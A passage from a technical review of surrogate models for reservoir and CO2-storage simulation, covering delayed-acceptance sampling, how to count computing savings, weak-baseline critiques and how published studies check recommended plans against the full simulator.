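|---|---|---|
| Detailed runs used to build the correction | 100 | 150 |
| Median error in NPV before correction | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Median error in NPV after correction | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Best NPV, uncorrected coarse model | $2.45 billion | $2.79 billion |
| Best NPV, corrected coarse model | $2.68 billion | $3.00 billion |
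| Best NPV, detailed model | $2.70 billion | $2.89 billion |
| Estimated reduction in computing | 46 times | 8 times |

All the NPVs in the table come from the detailed model, so they don't include any error in the correction. The four-well result is good evidence that the correction helps, because every method had 25 searches. In the eight-well case, there were only five searches on the detailed model, but their median NPV was higher than the median for the corrected model ($2.81 billion against $2.76 billion). A search on the corrected model found the best plan because that model was fast enough to allow more searches.

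The correction has no convergence guarantee. It also made a few of the 20 test predictions in the four-well case worse. The uncorrected searches that supplied the training plans ended at quite different well positions from the corrected searches. The final detailed runs were therefore still necessary. An operator who wanted a convergence guarantee could use the surrogate management framework, with the corrected model in the search step and the detailed simulator in the poll step.

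### Fitting a model to data

Engineers face the same problem when they use measurements to narrow down the possible maps of the rock. The usual method, Metropolis–Hastings sampling, repeatedly proposes a random move from the current map to another. Suppose the sampler is as likely to propose map v from map u as u from v. If v is 0.3 times as probable as u given the data, the sampler moves to v with probability 0.3. Otherwise it stays at u and counts u again. Over time, it visits each map in proportion to that map's probability given the data.

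If a surrogate replaces the simulator throughout, the sampler produces the surrogate's distribution, including any errors. Delayed acceptance avoids this by adding a second test. *Accelerating Metropolis–Hastings algorithms by Delayed Acceptance* (2015) traces the idea to Fox and Nicholls in 1997, and to a 2005 paper by Christen and Fox. Let π(u) be the probability of map u according to the simulator, up to a constant factor, and π̃(u) the same according to the surrogate. A proposed map v has to pass both tests:

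first test (surrogate): min[1, π̃(v)/π̃(u)]

second test (simulator): min[1, (π(v)/π(u)) / (π̃(v)/π̃(u))]

The sampler runs the simulator only for maps that pass the first test. Suppose map v is 0.5 times as probable as map u under the surrogate, but 0.3 times as probable under the simulator. A proposal to move from u to v passes the first test with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so it is accepted with probability 0.3. A proposal to move back from v to u always passes both tests. The ratio of the two acceptance probabilities is therefore 0.3, which matches the simulator's ratio.

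Now suppose the surrogate rates v far too low, at 0.1. The sampler moves to v with probability 0.1 and back with probability 0.33. The ratio is still 0.3, so the distribution is still correct, but the sampler makes both moves only a third as often. A poor surrogate therefore slows the sampler without changing the distribution it converges to. But if the surrogate gives a map zero probability, the sampler can never reach it.

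Lykkegaard, Dodwell and Moxey (2020), in *Accelerating Uncertainty Quantification of Groundwater Flow Modelling Using a Deep Neural Network*, warn that a very poor surrogate may slow the sampler so much that any run of practical length gives a biased answer. They reduce the problem by measuring the network's error at each simulator run and correcting later predictions for the average and spread of those errors.

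They tested this on an artificial aquifer described by 64 numbers. When training was not counted, networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 runs both produced independent samples about three times as fast as ordinary sampling. With training included, the network trained on 16,000 runs was the better choice and halved the total computing for each independent sample.

*Delayed acceptance sampling with Hamiltonian proposal subchains for random field materials inference* (Bérešová, Béreš and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain on real pressure measurements from around a tunnel in an underground laboratory in Canada. The model has 85 unknowns. Before each simulator run, the sampler makes 25 moves on a neural network, using the network's gradients to travel further. An independent sample took as much computing as about 33 simulator runs, compared with more than 2,000 without a surrogate.

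This more than 60-fold gain excludes the computing used to train the network. The figure for ordinary sampling is also only a rough lower bound, because that chain was too short for a reliable estimate. The results of the two studies therefore differ less than their headline figures suggest.

Bérešová and colleagues update the network during a warm-up period and then freeze it, because the usual proofs don't cover a network that keeps changing. Lykkegaard and colleagues keep updating their error correction. They argue that the changes shrink over time, and the correction did stabilize in their experiments, but they acknowledge that this is not a theoretical guarantee.

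*Randomized Reduced Forward Models for Efficient Metropolis--Hastings MCMC* (2020) lets the approximation depend on the current map, much as a trust-region search corrects its surrogate at the current plan. In the paper's applications, which include underground flow, the sampler became more efficient only with this dependence.

Delayed acceptance still takes a lot of computing when the simulator is slow, because every move to a new map requires at least one run. Bérešová and colleagues needed about 23 simulator runs for each independent sample, plus the time spent on the network. At two hours a run, 1,000 samples would take about five years on one machine. Running many chains in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing. *Deep surrogate accelerated delayed-acceptance HMC for Bayesian inference of spatio-temporal heat fluxes* (2022) nevertheless uses the second test,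 on the grounds that nobody can currently guarantee the accuracy of a deep-learning surrogate.

### Which method suits which problem

| Method | Guarantee | Number of inputs | Simulator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust region | Approaches a point where the simulator's slope is zero, if value and gradient match | Many, if the simulator supplies gradients | One per step, plus the gradient |
| Surrogate management framework | Similar, for a smooth cost and simple bounds, with any surrogate | 31 in the rotor test | A few per search step, and up to 2n per poll |
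| Expected improvement | Global optimum, but only under strong assumptions | Up to about 20 | Often about ten per input to start, then one per step |
| Learned correction of a coarse model | None | 8 and 16 well coordinates | 100 to 150, plus the final plans |
| Delayed acceptance | Samples eventually follow the simulator's own distribution | 64 and 85 unknowns | At least one per move |

Expected improvement is a sensible choice for the storage operator's five injection rates. About 50 initial runs would cover the range, and the search can then move between distant regions. If the simulator has an adjoint solver, a trust region is also attractive. For designs with very many inputs, a method that uses gradients may be the only practical option. Without gradients, the choice between a trust region and polling matters less, since both take several runs per input over a few rounds.

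The operator can also combine methods, using expected improvement to find a good region and then polling around the best plan. If the poll uses a spacing of 1% in each rate and all ten neighbours are worse, no single rate change of that size would improve the plan. Changing two rates together might still improve it, because the poll tests only one rate at a time.

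## Counting what the surrogate saves

In the running example, a surrogate call takes one second and a simulator run takes two hours, so each call is 7,200 times faster. The overall speedup is far smaller, because the operator still needs two-hour simulator runs to produce the training data, and more runs to test the surrogate and check its plans.

### The full account

Let D be the number of simulator runs that a direct search, one without a surrogate, needs for one decision. Let T be the training runs, V the test runs and C the check runs for each decision. For M similar decisions,

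saving = M·D / (T + V + M·C + F)

where F is the time spent fitting and searching the surrogate, converted into simulator runs. When a run takes two hours, an hour of fitting adds only half a run, so F can be ignored for now. With D = 500, T = 100, V = 20 and C = 10, the account looks like this:

| Decisions | Direct search (runs) | With the surrogate (runs) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 130 | 3.8-fold |
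| 3 | 1,500 | 150 | 10-fold |
| 10 | 5,000 | 220 | 23-fold |
| 100 | 50,000 | 1,120 | 45-fold |

For a single decision, the surrogate reduces 42 days of computing to 11. The saving can never exceed D/C, or 50-fold, because every decision needs its own checks.

The saving is 23-fold only if the surrogate stays valid for all ten decisions. If the operator has to repeat the training and testing for every decision, the saving stays at 3.8-fold. If each decision after the first needs 30 new training runs, the total is 490 runs and the saving is 10-fold.

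Waiting time can shrink by more than computing time, because training runs don't depend on each other. On 50 machines, the operator could finish the training and test runs in six hours and the checks in another two. In a direct search, the next plans depend on earlier results. If 20 plans can run at once, the search takes 25 rounds, or 50 hours.

Asher and colleagues would also count the effort of applying the method, such as changing the simulator's code. *Managing computational complexity using surrogate models*, a 2020 review of more than 200 papers, recommends weighing accuracy, computing time and problem size together, and notes that authors generally use a single measure.

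### The well-control study

Valiyev and colleagues report a speed-up of about 1,000 times for their well-pressure schedules. Their direct search took about 500 simulator runs of 5 to 18 minutes each, and they put the total at one to two days. The search on the surrogate took one to two minutes, and they list it as needing no simulator runs.

That leaves out the 50 to 150 runs that trained the surrogate. With those and two more to check the first and last schedules of a search, the total is 52 to 152 runs, compared with 500 without the surrogate. The surrogate therefore cuts the runs for one search by a factor of 3 to 10, and the search yields a schedule whose predicted production was within 5% of the simulator's.

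More searches on the same surrogate would increase the saving. Six searches would take 3,000 simulator runs directly and 62 to 162 with the surrogate, which is 18 to 48 times fewer. But the network's only inputs are the well pressures, so a well in different rock, or the same well with a different assumption about how stress affects the rock, would need new training runs.

The figure of 500 runs also depends on how the direct search gets its gradients. The simulator doesn't supply them, so estimating one gradient for about 20 pressures takes about 21 runs, and 500 runs are enough for about 24 gradients. With an adjoint solver, 24 gradients might take about 50 runs, and the surrogate would then save nothing on a single search.

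### What one more run is worth

One more simulator run is worthwhile if the expected loss it would avert exceeds its cost. It can avert a loss only if some possible result would change the decision.

A plan with a predicted peak pressure 0.3 MPa below the limit has about a 27% chance of exceeding the limit in the simulator. If discovering the breach after injection starts would cost $3 million, and changing the plan beforehand would cost $0.5 million, then checking the plan first saves an expected 0.27 × $2.5 million, or about $0.7 million.

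If the run costs $500 in computing and staff time, the operator should clearly do it. Even if a drilling rig costing $300,000 a day stood idle for the two hours, the total would be $25,500, and the check would still be worth the money unless the chance of a breach were below about 1%. This assumes that the simulator predicts the breach correctly. If it caught only half the breaches that would occur in the field, the averted loss would be half as large.

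The same rule helps the operator decide when to stop simulating further plans. Here the possible loss comes from settling for the best plan simulated so far when another is better. The average loss that a run averts is the plan's expected improvement, converted into money. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 2% of the project's value, the figures are:

| Predicted value relative to the best simulated plan | Expected improvement | On a $500 million project | On a $1 million project |
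|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.80% | $4.0 million | $8,000 |
| 2% lower | 0.17% | $830,000 | $1,700 |
| 4% lower | 0.017% | $85,000 | $170 |
| 6% lower | 0.0008% | $3,800 | $8 |

At $500 a run, the operator of the large project should be willing to simulate plans predicted to be up to about 7% worse than the best one. On the small project, the cut-off is about 3%. The larger cut-off is less reliable, because a plan predicted to be 7% worse can turn out better only if the surrogate is wrong by more than three standard deviations, and few test sets are big enough to measure how often that happens.

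### When a direct search does better

The account so far is based on a direct search that needs 500 runs, but a better search might need far fewer. In 2012, Saman Razavi and colleagues reported that optimisation was sometimes more effective without a surrogate. According to Asher and colleagues, Razavi's group considered some of the optimism about data-driven surrogates ill-founded.

*Developing Efficient Strategies for Automatic Calibration of Computationally Intensive Environmental Models* (Razavi, 2013) ties a surrogate's success to the computing budget. The storage operator therefore needs to know how good a plan a direct search would find in the 130 runs that the surrogate uses. If the direct search makes nearly all its progress in those runs, the surrogate's 3.8-fold saving is worth little.

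Razavi also describes model preemption, a way to shorten the direct search itself. When engineers fit a model to measurements, the mismatch can build up during a run. Once it is too large for the run to help the search, the computer stops the run. The search gives exactly the same result, in some cases with as much as 90% less computing. A saving that large would cut the operator's 500 runs to the equivalent of 50, fewer than the surrogate needs for training alone. Preemption is harder to use when the result depends on income that arrives late in the run.

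Neural networks have improved a great deal since then, but the strength of the direct search still matters. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, added the same kind of network to different searches and counted how many of 117 test problems each solved to high accuracy:

| Search | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|
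| Basic search, network suggests extra plans | 67 | 84 |
| Basic search, network replaces the gradient | 67 | 65 |
| Stronger trust-region search, network suggests extra plans | 88 | 86 |

In the first and third rows, the search kept a suggested plan only if the true function confirmed the improvement. The network helped the basic search a lot, but the stronger search had little room to improve. Py-BOBYQA, a published program that uses simple interpolation instead of a neural network, solved 103.

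The problems were mostly small, with up to 16 inputs, and the networks learned from points the search had already visited. The results don't rule out a larger gain from a surrogate trained beforehand and reused, but they suggest that an engineer should try a good direct search before crediting a surrogate with the savings.

### Weak baselines

The simulator's speed is just as easy to understate. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed research that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024). Of the 76 papers they found that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, they judged that 60 (79%) had compared against a weak baseline.

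A fair speed comparison between a surrogate and a simulator follows two rules. The first is to compare them at equal accuracy or equal running time. A simulator can also run faster on a coarser, less accurate grid, so timing an approximate network against a highly accurate simulation exaggerates the network's advantage. The second rule is to compare the surrogate against a numerical method that is efficient for the problem.

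McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, which beat the machine-learning method in seven. In the most cited of the ten papers, the network's advantage fell from 1,000-fold to 7-fold. In the second most cited, a network reported as 24 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower.

The literature search ended in April 2023 and excluded papers on flow through porous rock, flows of several fluids and carbon dioxide injection, so the 79% figure provides little direct evidence about reservoir surrogates. Later work has partly filled this gap by counting how many simulator calls a surrogate must replace to save as much computation as its training used.

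*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a widely used neural operator with an efficient standard solver of equal accuracy on a simple two-dimensional model of flow through porous rock. No network with an error below 1% broke even before about 31,000 calls.

A finer grid slowed the network, but the network's accuracy depended mainly on the amount of training data, so a coarse simulation could still match that accuracy. On the finest grid, with 500 or fewer training runs, one network call took longer than a simulation of the same accuracy, so the network could never save time overall.

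The original paper on this neural operator also includes an application. Each call to the surrogate was 440 times faster than a call to the solver, but the study needed only 30,000 calls, and generating the data and training took about 12 hours. The whole job therefore took about 12 hours instead of 18, a 1.5-fold speedup.

A surrogate saves much more time when the simulator is slow. In Huang and colleagues' test on the coarsest grid, each simulation took 8.9 milliseconds, so the four minutes spent training the surrogate on 1,000 examples was enough time to run about 28,000 simulations. For the storage operator, four minutes is a thirtieth of one run.

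*Breakeven complexity* (Zhang, Marwah and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across several problems. The networks needed hundreds of thousands of calls to break even on simple benchmark equations, but typically only a few thousand on flows past several obstacles. One simulation of these flows takes about 1,000 times as long as one of the simplest problems. Even a slightly coarser simulation of them was much less accurate, so there was no fast simulator of equal accuracy to use instead.

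*KernelOnet* (2026) reports break-even points of 360 and 580 calls for two networks on one problem, and no break-even point on problems where a standard method takes less than a millisecond. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026) finds that standard solvers outperform neural operators once the accuracy target is tight enough, even in a comparison designed to favour neural operators.

The storage operator should therefore compare the surrogate with a coarser simulator as well as the full one. Suppose a coarse run takes five minutes and is as accurate as the surrogate. Testing the coarse simulator on 20 plans, searching with 500 coarse runs and checking ten plans in the full simulator would take about 103 hours, against 260 hours for the surrogate. The surrogate would take less total time only from the fifth decision onward. Razavi also judges simplified-physics models generally more reliable.

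### Reuse, real-time control and large uncertainty studies

There are three good replies to these criticisms. The first is that training runs can be reused. If they already exist, or several projects share them, a new decision doesn't require new ones. Huang and colleagues consider this the case where neural operators are easiest to defend. In the running example, the surrogate is already trained and tested, so the next decision gets the full 50-fold saving.

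A surrogate is harder to reuse for a reservoir than for a fixed benchmark, because new field data change the maps of the rock. Kim and Durlofsky, for example, retrained their oil-field surrogate after each of four updates. An operator who expects to make ten decisions should count how many will come before the next update.

Real-time control is different because each answer is needed by a deadline. The braking-distance networks described earlier took 544,000 training runs, but the reference model is too slow to use on board, however much total computing it would save. Zhang and colleagues accept that a surrogate can be worthwhile here even if training it takes substantial computing, as long as it is faster than a standard solver with a similar error.

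Some uncertainty studies would not happen without a surrogate. Han and Durlofsky's search for maps of the rock that fit the measurements would have taken 34 to 79 years with the simulator alone. Their 4,000 training runs and 500 test runs took about 41 days of computing, so the surrogate reduced the total computing roughly 300- to 700-fold, even if it is used for only this study. A more efficient sampling method would narrow the gap but hardly close it.

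Smaller studies save less. Christelis and Hughes used Gaussian-process surrogates for uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of linked groundwater and river models. They report that this reduced overall computing by 70–90%, or about 3-fold to 10-fold, similar to the corrected figure for the well-control study.

### Splitting a fixed budget

An operator with a fixed number of simulator runs has to divide them between training the surrogate and checking its plans. More training makes the surrogate more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Suppose the error is 2% after 100 training runs and falls with the square root of their number. If the operator has 120 runs for training and checks, and simulates the plans with the highest predictions among the 1,000 candidates, the results are roughly these:

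| Training runs | Check runs | Surrogate error | Expected loss compared with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 | 1 | 1.83% | 1.0% |
| 115 | 5 | 1.87% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 20 | 2.00% | below 0.05% |

Moving four runs from training to checking hardly affects the surrogate's accuracy but adds about 0.8% of the average plan's value, or $4 million. Going from five checks to 20 adds much less, but may still be worthwhile if many of the leading plans are near the pressure limit.

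Training becomes more worthwhile relative to checking when the search can generate millions of plans, because 20 checks then cover a tiny share of the good ones. The same is true when the surrogate will be used for many decisions, because each one benefits from the same training runs but needs its own checks.

Test runs are easier to cut if the operator will simulate the recommended plan anyway. Cross-validation can then give a rough estimate of the error, and the operator can use the 20 runs to generate more training data or simulate more shortlisted plans. If nobody will check the plan, cutting the tests saves too little to justify losing the only direct evidence of the surrogate's errors on new plans.

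When the simulator is fast, fitting the surrogate can also take up a meaningful share of the budget. Zhang and colleagues used small budgets to test different splits between generating data and training the network, then used the trend to predict the best split for larger budgets. When a simulator run takes two hours, the operator usually has enough budget to train the network fully.

### Faster simulators

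Simulators that run on graphics processors can change this account considerably. Suppose fitting and tuning the storage operator's surrogate takes ten hours, and a new simulator cuts each run from two hours to six minutes:

| | Two-hour runs | Six-minute runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 1,000 hours | 50 hours |
| Surrogate, including fitting | 270 hours | 23 hours |
| Saving | 3.7-fold | 2.2-fold |
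| Time saved | 730 hours | 27 hours |

Saving a month of computing is a good reason to build a surrogate, but saving 27 hours may not be if an engineer has to spend a week building and testing it. The faster simulator also shortens each check run, so the operator can simulate a longer shortlist or test the chosen plan on more maps of the rock.

Comparing a surrogate on a GPU with a simulator on a CPU partly measures the difference in hardware. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison favours the network in this way, since they ran the standard solver on a single CPU core. Zhang and colleagues ran both the solver and the networks on GPUs, and the networks still reached break-even after a few thousand calls for the flows past obstacles.

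The surrogate's advantage may also return if engineers use the simulator's extra speed to add detail. As problems got harder in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the time for a simulation of matching accuracy grew much faster than the time for a network call. If the storage operator added rock deformation to the new simulator and a run took two hours again, the saving would return to 3.7-fold, provided 100 training runs were still enough.

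## What published subsurface studies check

Engineers who use a surrogate to search for a plan for an oil field or a carbon dioxide store often run the recommended plan in the simulator before they publish. They differ in how many plans they run, and in whether they report the direction of the surrogate's error and how far the plan stays below its limits.

### What a surrogate study should report

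Asher and colleagues judge surrogates by three criteria. If the aim is speed, the surrogate should save a lot of computing, even after counting the simulator runs used to fit it and the time spent combining the two models. It should let engineers analyse and test the original model more thoroughly. Its builders should also give some indication of the uncertainty it adds.

According to one review of groundwater modelling, a large body of work on data-driven surrogates "seemingly ignores major drawbacks to the methods". For instance, engineers often dealt with the limit on the number of inputs to a surrogate by treating the aquifer as uniform, or by assuming that they already knew its properties, as Yan and Minsker did in a 2006 study using neural networks. Such a surrogate may match its simulator closely, but plans based on it depend on a single description of the aquifer.

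Asher and colleagues also thought the savings from surrogates were less impressive than they looked. The largest saving in an earlier review of water-resources surrogates was a 97% cut in simulator runs. They point out that an engineer could save as much time by running the original model in parallel on a 30-core machine. Changing the compiler, the program that turns the simulator's code into machine instructions, can also make one widely used groundwater simulator almost eight times faster. Running in parallel only shortens the wait, while changing the compiler also reduces the amount of computing needed.

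None of the three criteria requires a simulator run of the recommended plan, although the review's advice to validate the whole analysis implies one.

### Re-running two hundred oil-field plans

Ng, Jahanbani Ghahfarokhi and Wiranda (2023), in *Fast Well Control Optimization with Two-Stage Proxy Modeling*, did much more checking than a single re-run. They studied waterflooding, in which an operator pumps water into a reservoir to push oil towards the producing wells. Their test model is based on the Namorado field off Brazil and has 36,739 active cells. Each plan has 200 control settings, chosen to maximise net present value.

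Ng and colleagues used three neural networks to predict how much liquid the field produces at each date, what share of it is water, and how much water the wells inject. A formula then turns these predictions into a value. They first fitted "global" networks to injection plans spread over the whole range, then used these networks to search for good plans 110 times and simulated the resulting plans. They fitted new "local" networks to 100 of those runs and tested them on the other ten. The local networks' training runs therefore came from the region of good plans, much as in Tang and Durlofsky's correction of a coarse oil model.

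They did this twice, once with a genetic algorithm (an evolutionary search) and once with a particle swarm, where candidate plans move towards the best ones found so far. On ten unseen runs, the average error in liquid production was 4.3% for the global networks and between 2.3% and 3.0% for the local ones. The local networks' error may be lower partly because their test was easier. Their ten test plans were all optimised, and probably more alike than the widely spread plans used to test the global networks.

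The more useful evidence comes from the end of the search. Ng and colleagues ran 200 final searches with each method and simulated every plan that came out. The error in net present value was mostly between 0 and 3%, compared with 0 to 5% for plans found on the global networks. These are the results for the plan with the highest simulated value from each method:

| | Genetic algorithm | Particle swarm |
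|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's prediction | $6,132 million | $5,854 million |
| Simulator's value | $6,106 million | $5,976 million |
| Surrogate's error | +0.4% | −2.0% |
| Plan from one search on the simulator | $6,055 million | $5,833 million |

The table does not show how much the surrogates overrate their plans, because choosing the plan with the highest simulated value favours plans that the surrogate underrated. The ranges of 0 to 3% and 0 to 5% do not show this either, because they ignore the sign of the error. The average signed error over all 200 plans would show whether choosing plans by predicted value had favoured those that the surrogate overrated.

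Ng and colleagues also based their headline gains on the surrogate's predictions, although they had the simulator's values. They report that the two methods improved on the best initial plan, worth $5,457 million, by 12.4% and 7.3%. With the simulator's values, the gains are 11.9% and 9.5%. The first method still does better, but the second, the particle swarm, did noticeably better than the paper reports.

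Re-running the surrogate's plan on the simulator shows how far the surrogate misjudged that plan, while a separate search on the simulator gives an idea of how much value the surrogate's errors lost. Here they seem to have lost none, since the surrogate's best plans beat the directly optimised ones by 0.8% and 2.5%. But this compares the best of 200 surrogate searches with a single direct search, so it is little guide to how good a typical surrogate search was. *Assessing proxy and AI models performance in waterflooding* uses a similar design, comparing eight surrogates with full simulation on PUNQ-S3, a standard test reservoir.

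The whole surrogate procedure took about two days, compared with twelve for a direct search, which is the reported sixfold saving. The published search settings, 30 plans in each of 200 rounds, require 6,000 evaluations. If the direct search used those settings, 200 re-runs would take about 0.4 days. If the two days don't include them, the saving would still be fivefold.

Ng and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one map of the rock, so their best plan would still need to be run on other maps, as described earlier.

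### Limits that apply on every map and at every step

*Deep-Learning-Based Reservoir Surrogate Achieves Optimization Under Uncertainty*, in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* (JPT), describes a harder waterflooding problem. The search maximises net present value over a set of geological realisations, and the plan must keep quantities such as well pressure within limits at every control step. Kim and Durlofsky built their surrogate for a similar task.

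The surrogate in the JPT article has four parts. An encoder compresses the maps of pressure and saturation into a short list of numbers, z. A transition network predicts the next list from the current one and the well settings u:

zₜ₊₁ = A(zₜ)·zₜ + B(zₜ)·uₜ

An output network predicts well pressures and rates, and a decoder turns the list back into maps. *Optimization of Pressure Management Strategies for Geological CO2 Sequestration* (2024), which uses the same type of surrogate, explains that the network recomputes the tables of coefficients A and B from the current state at each step. Each step is therefore a linear calculation, even though the reservoir's overall behavior is nonlinear.

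Predicting the wells' outputs directly from the compressed state suits this problem because the limits apply to those outputs. But each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors can build up over time, as they did for gas in the Norne study.

JPT's *History Matching and Forecasting 2025* (2025) praises the surrogate's "remarkable accuracy" on SPE10, another standard test reservoir, and notes that the work so far covers only a sector of a field. When a plan must meet many limits, a surrogate with good average accuracy can still approve a plan that breaches some of them. Suppose a plan has four limits at each of ten steps on 20 maps, for a total of 800 conditions. If the surrogate wrongly passes 1% of them, the plan will break about eight. Finding these takes only 20 simulator runs, one per map, because each run tests all 40 conditions for its map.

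### A recommended plan next to a training run

*Optimization of Offshore Saline Aquifer CO2 Storage in Smeaheia* (Amiri, Jahanbani Ghahfarokhi et al., 2024) studies an aquifer off the west coast of Norway that may store carbon dioxide on a large scale. The simulator has about 1.5 million cells and takes six hours per run. Two neural networks, one for pressure and one for saturation, reproduce a full map in about a minute. The reported 300-fold speed-up comes from these times.

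Amiri and colleagues trained the networks on seven simulator runs, each with a constant injection rate for 50 years. Every cell at every date counted as a separate example, giving around 18 million in all. They set aside 10% of the examples for testing. The average saturation error was 0.0042 on both the test and training examples. Because the test examples came from the same seven runs, this is weak evidence of how accurate the networks would be at a new injection rate.

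The team also simulated an eighth rate as a blind test, which was more informative. An early version of the pressure network, trained on the cells where pressure changed most, failed on the blind run, so the team trained it on randomly chosen cells instead. The final network had an average pressure error of 0.05 to 0.08 bar on that run. But the team had also used the blind run to adjust the networks, so it was no longer an independent test.

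The blind test also showed that errors can build up when networks predict one step at a time. An early saturation network had an average error of about 0.01 for a single step, but when the team chained such networks together, the error reached 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. They switched to a network that predicts any date directly from the starting conditions.

Amiri and colleagues report in their abstract that the surrogates are 99% accurate. This probably refers to pressure, where the error in most cells is below 1% of the pressure itself. Saturation is harder to predict, with errors below 0.1 in most of the plume but as high as 0.2 to 0.3 at some spots. One of the plan's two limits is a saturation of 0.1 near the points where gas would begin to spill into a neighbouring zone, so an error of 0.2 there could mean that a plan that appears safe would leak. Amiri and colleagues left some room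 for this by applying the limit about ten grid columns short of the nearest spill point. The other limit is 150 bar for the pressure beneath the caprock, the layer that seals the store. The caprock should fracture at about 187 bar.

A genetic algorithm then evaluated 10,000 combinations of injection rate and duration in 50 minutes. The recommended plan was to inject 4.68 million cubic metres a day, measured at surface conditions, for the full 50 years. Amiri and colleagues report a total of about 170 million tonnes, although their figure of 3.2 million tonnes a year would give 160 million.

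They ran this plan in the simulator, continued the run for 28 years after injection stopped, and found no sign of gas moving towards the neighbouring zone. The maps of pressure and saturation matched the surrogates' closely. This is direct evidence for the plan, at least on this map of the rock. It is much weaker evidence for the surrogates, because the recommended plan was almost a copy of one of the seven training runs, which had a rate of 4.7 million cubic metres a day.

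The study also had little need for a surrogate. All 20 leading plans used the full 50 years, so the search only had to find the highest rate that met both limits. If saturation and pressure rise with the injection rate, an engineer can find it by simulating the middle of the range, discarding the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeating. Seven simulator runs would find the rate to within about 1%. The surrogates took nine runs, with seven for training, one for the blind test and one for the final check. Surrogates would be more useful for a plan with several wells and rates that change over time, but seven training runs would be far too few for that.

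### Plan scores without a stated source

In some studies it is hard to tell which model produced the main result. *Brownian Bridge Augmented Surrogate Simulation and Injection Planning for Geological CO2 Storage* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to choose injection settings step by step. It compares the network with four other methods on ten datasets of simulated injection projects.

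A Brownian bridge is a random path whose two ends are fixed. If it starts at z₀ and has to reach z_T at time T, its average position at time t lies on a straight line between them:

average position at t = (1 − t/T)·z₀ + (t/T)·z_T

Bai and colleagues use a compressed form of the data to draw such a line from the current storage score to a high one. They then train the planning network to choose settings whose predicted score follows the line. A surrogate predicts these scores, so the training carries the same danger as a search on a surrogate.

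The team tested the surrogates themselves on held-out data, split by whole projects, with 80% for training and 10% for testing. In the largest dataset, with 450 projects, adding the Brownian bridge to one type of network cut its mean squared error from 0.00176 to 0.00140. The smallest datasets have only 50 projects, so their test sets contain five.

The team scored each plan by adding the average injection rate and the share of injected gas that stays underground, then subtracting the average production rate and the standard deviation of the pressure. The new planner scored between 1.33 and 1.40 on every dataset, while an evolutionary search scored between 0.31 and 1.21.

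Bai and colleagues write that they compare scores from both the surrogate and the simulator, but they publish only one score for each method on each dataset and do not say which of the two produced it. They state that the evolutionary search used the surrogate to evaluate its candidates. On the simpler reservoir, the new planner scored 1.351 when the surrogate was trained on 40 projects and 1.356 when it was trained on 360. If these scores came from the simulator, the planner needs very little data, but if they came from the surrogate, their steadiness may only show that the planner had learned to reach the target it was trained on.

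The team used ECLIPSE, a commercial simulator, to run some plans from the new planner and its strongest rival. The new planner's plans gave higher gas saturations and steadier pressures, and spread the gas more evenly. These results suggest that its advantage is at least partly real, but the team presented them as plots, without the storage score. A short table of each plan's storage score in the surrogate and in ECLIPSE would have shown how much of the advantage remains in the simulator.

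The score would also be a poor basis for approving a plan. It penalises changes in pressure but sets no limit on pressure, so a plan that held the pressure steady above the rock's fracture pressure would incur no penalty.

### Choosing a site instead of a plan

The surrogate in *Fourier Neural Operator based surrogates for CO2 storage in realistic geologies* (Chandra, Koch and colleagues, 2024) is a neural operator meant for screening storage sites. Its nine inputs describe the site, including its permeability, slope, temperature and number of rock layers. They don't include the injection rate or well position, so the study had no injection plan to re-run in a simulator. The surrogate predicts mass, saturation and pressure at eight dates, from the end of 20 years of injection to 1,000 years later.

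The team, from Shell, Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, used 10,330 simulator runs for training and 2,593 for testing, with inputs drawn evenly from wide ranges. Random test runs are appropriate here because nobody is optimising a plan. The team also chose outputs that matter for the decision. One is how far the gas travels, measured to the edge of the area that holds 90% of its mass. Accuracy for this distance fell slightly as the plume moved. Another is the pressure at the point where the simulator's pressure is highest, usually near the well. R² was above 0.97 both there and at randomly chosen points.

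They also checked the largest pressure error anywhere in each test case. It was small in most cases, with about ten outliers in about 2,600 test runs. That is fewer than one in 200, a much stronger result than any of the other studies could give.

Chandra and colleagues also penalized errors in the total mass of carbon dioxide during training. A moderate penalty reduced the mass error and left the errors in saturation and travel distance about the same. The largest penalty made those two errors worse. This supports the earlier warning that the total can be correct even when the gas is in the wrong place.

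To warn users about bad predictions, the team trained four networks with slightly different settings and measured how much they disagreed about the travel distance. Large disagreements tended to go with large errors. The team suggests running such cases in the simulator and adding the results to the training data. Among the studies in this section that search or screen with a fixed surrogate, this is the clearest attempt to meet Asher and colleagues' third criterion, although the four networks may still share an error.

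An engineer who ranks hundreds of sites by predicted travel distance is running a search, so they should simulate the leading sites before choosing among them.

Chandra and colleagues are also unusually open about how much computing they used. One surrogate call is around 100,000 times faster than a simulation. But generating the data and training the networks took about 109,400 hours of processor time, while simulating the 20,000 cases needed to assess a typical site would take 168,700. For one site, the surrogate therefore reduces processor time by a factor of about 1.5. The training total counts an hour on a graphics processor the same as an hour on an ordinary one, but this matters little because simulations took nearly all of the time.

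Even that small saving depends on needing 20,000 cases. If a site's uncertainties matched the ranges used for training, averages from the 12,923 simulations already done would have a random error only about 24% larger than averages from 20,000. The surrogate becomes worthwhile with the second site, and more so with each later one, if the sites stay within its training ranges.

### Letting the simulator score every plan

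Fotias and Gaganis (2026), in *Inducing Permutation Invariant Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Carbon Capture and Storage*, avoided relying on a surrogate's value for any plan by running every proposed plan in the simulator. They placed wells in a model of the Johansen formation, another possible storage site off Norway. Each search began with three simulator runs. They then used a Gaussian process and a version of expected improvement to choose two plans at a time, ran both in the simulator, and refitted the Gaussian process. After ten rounds, each search had used 23 simulator runs, and its best plan already had a simulated value.

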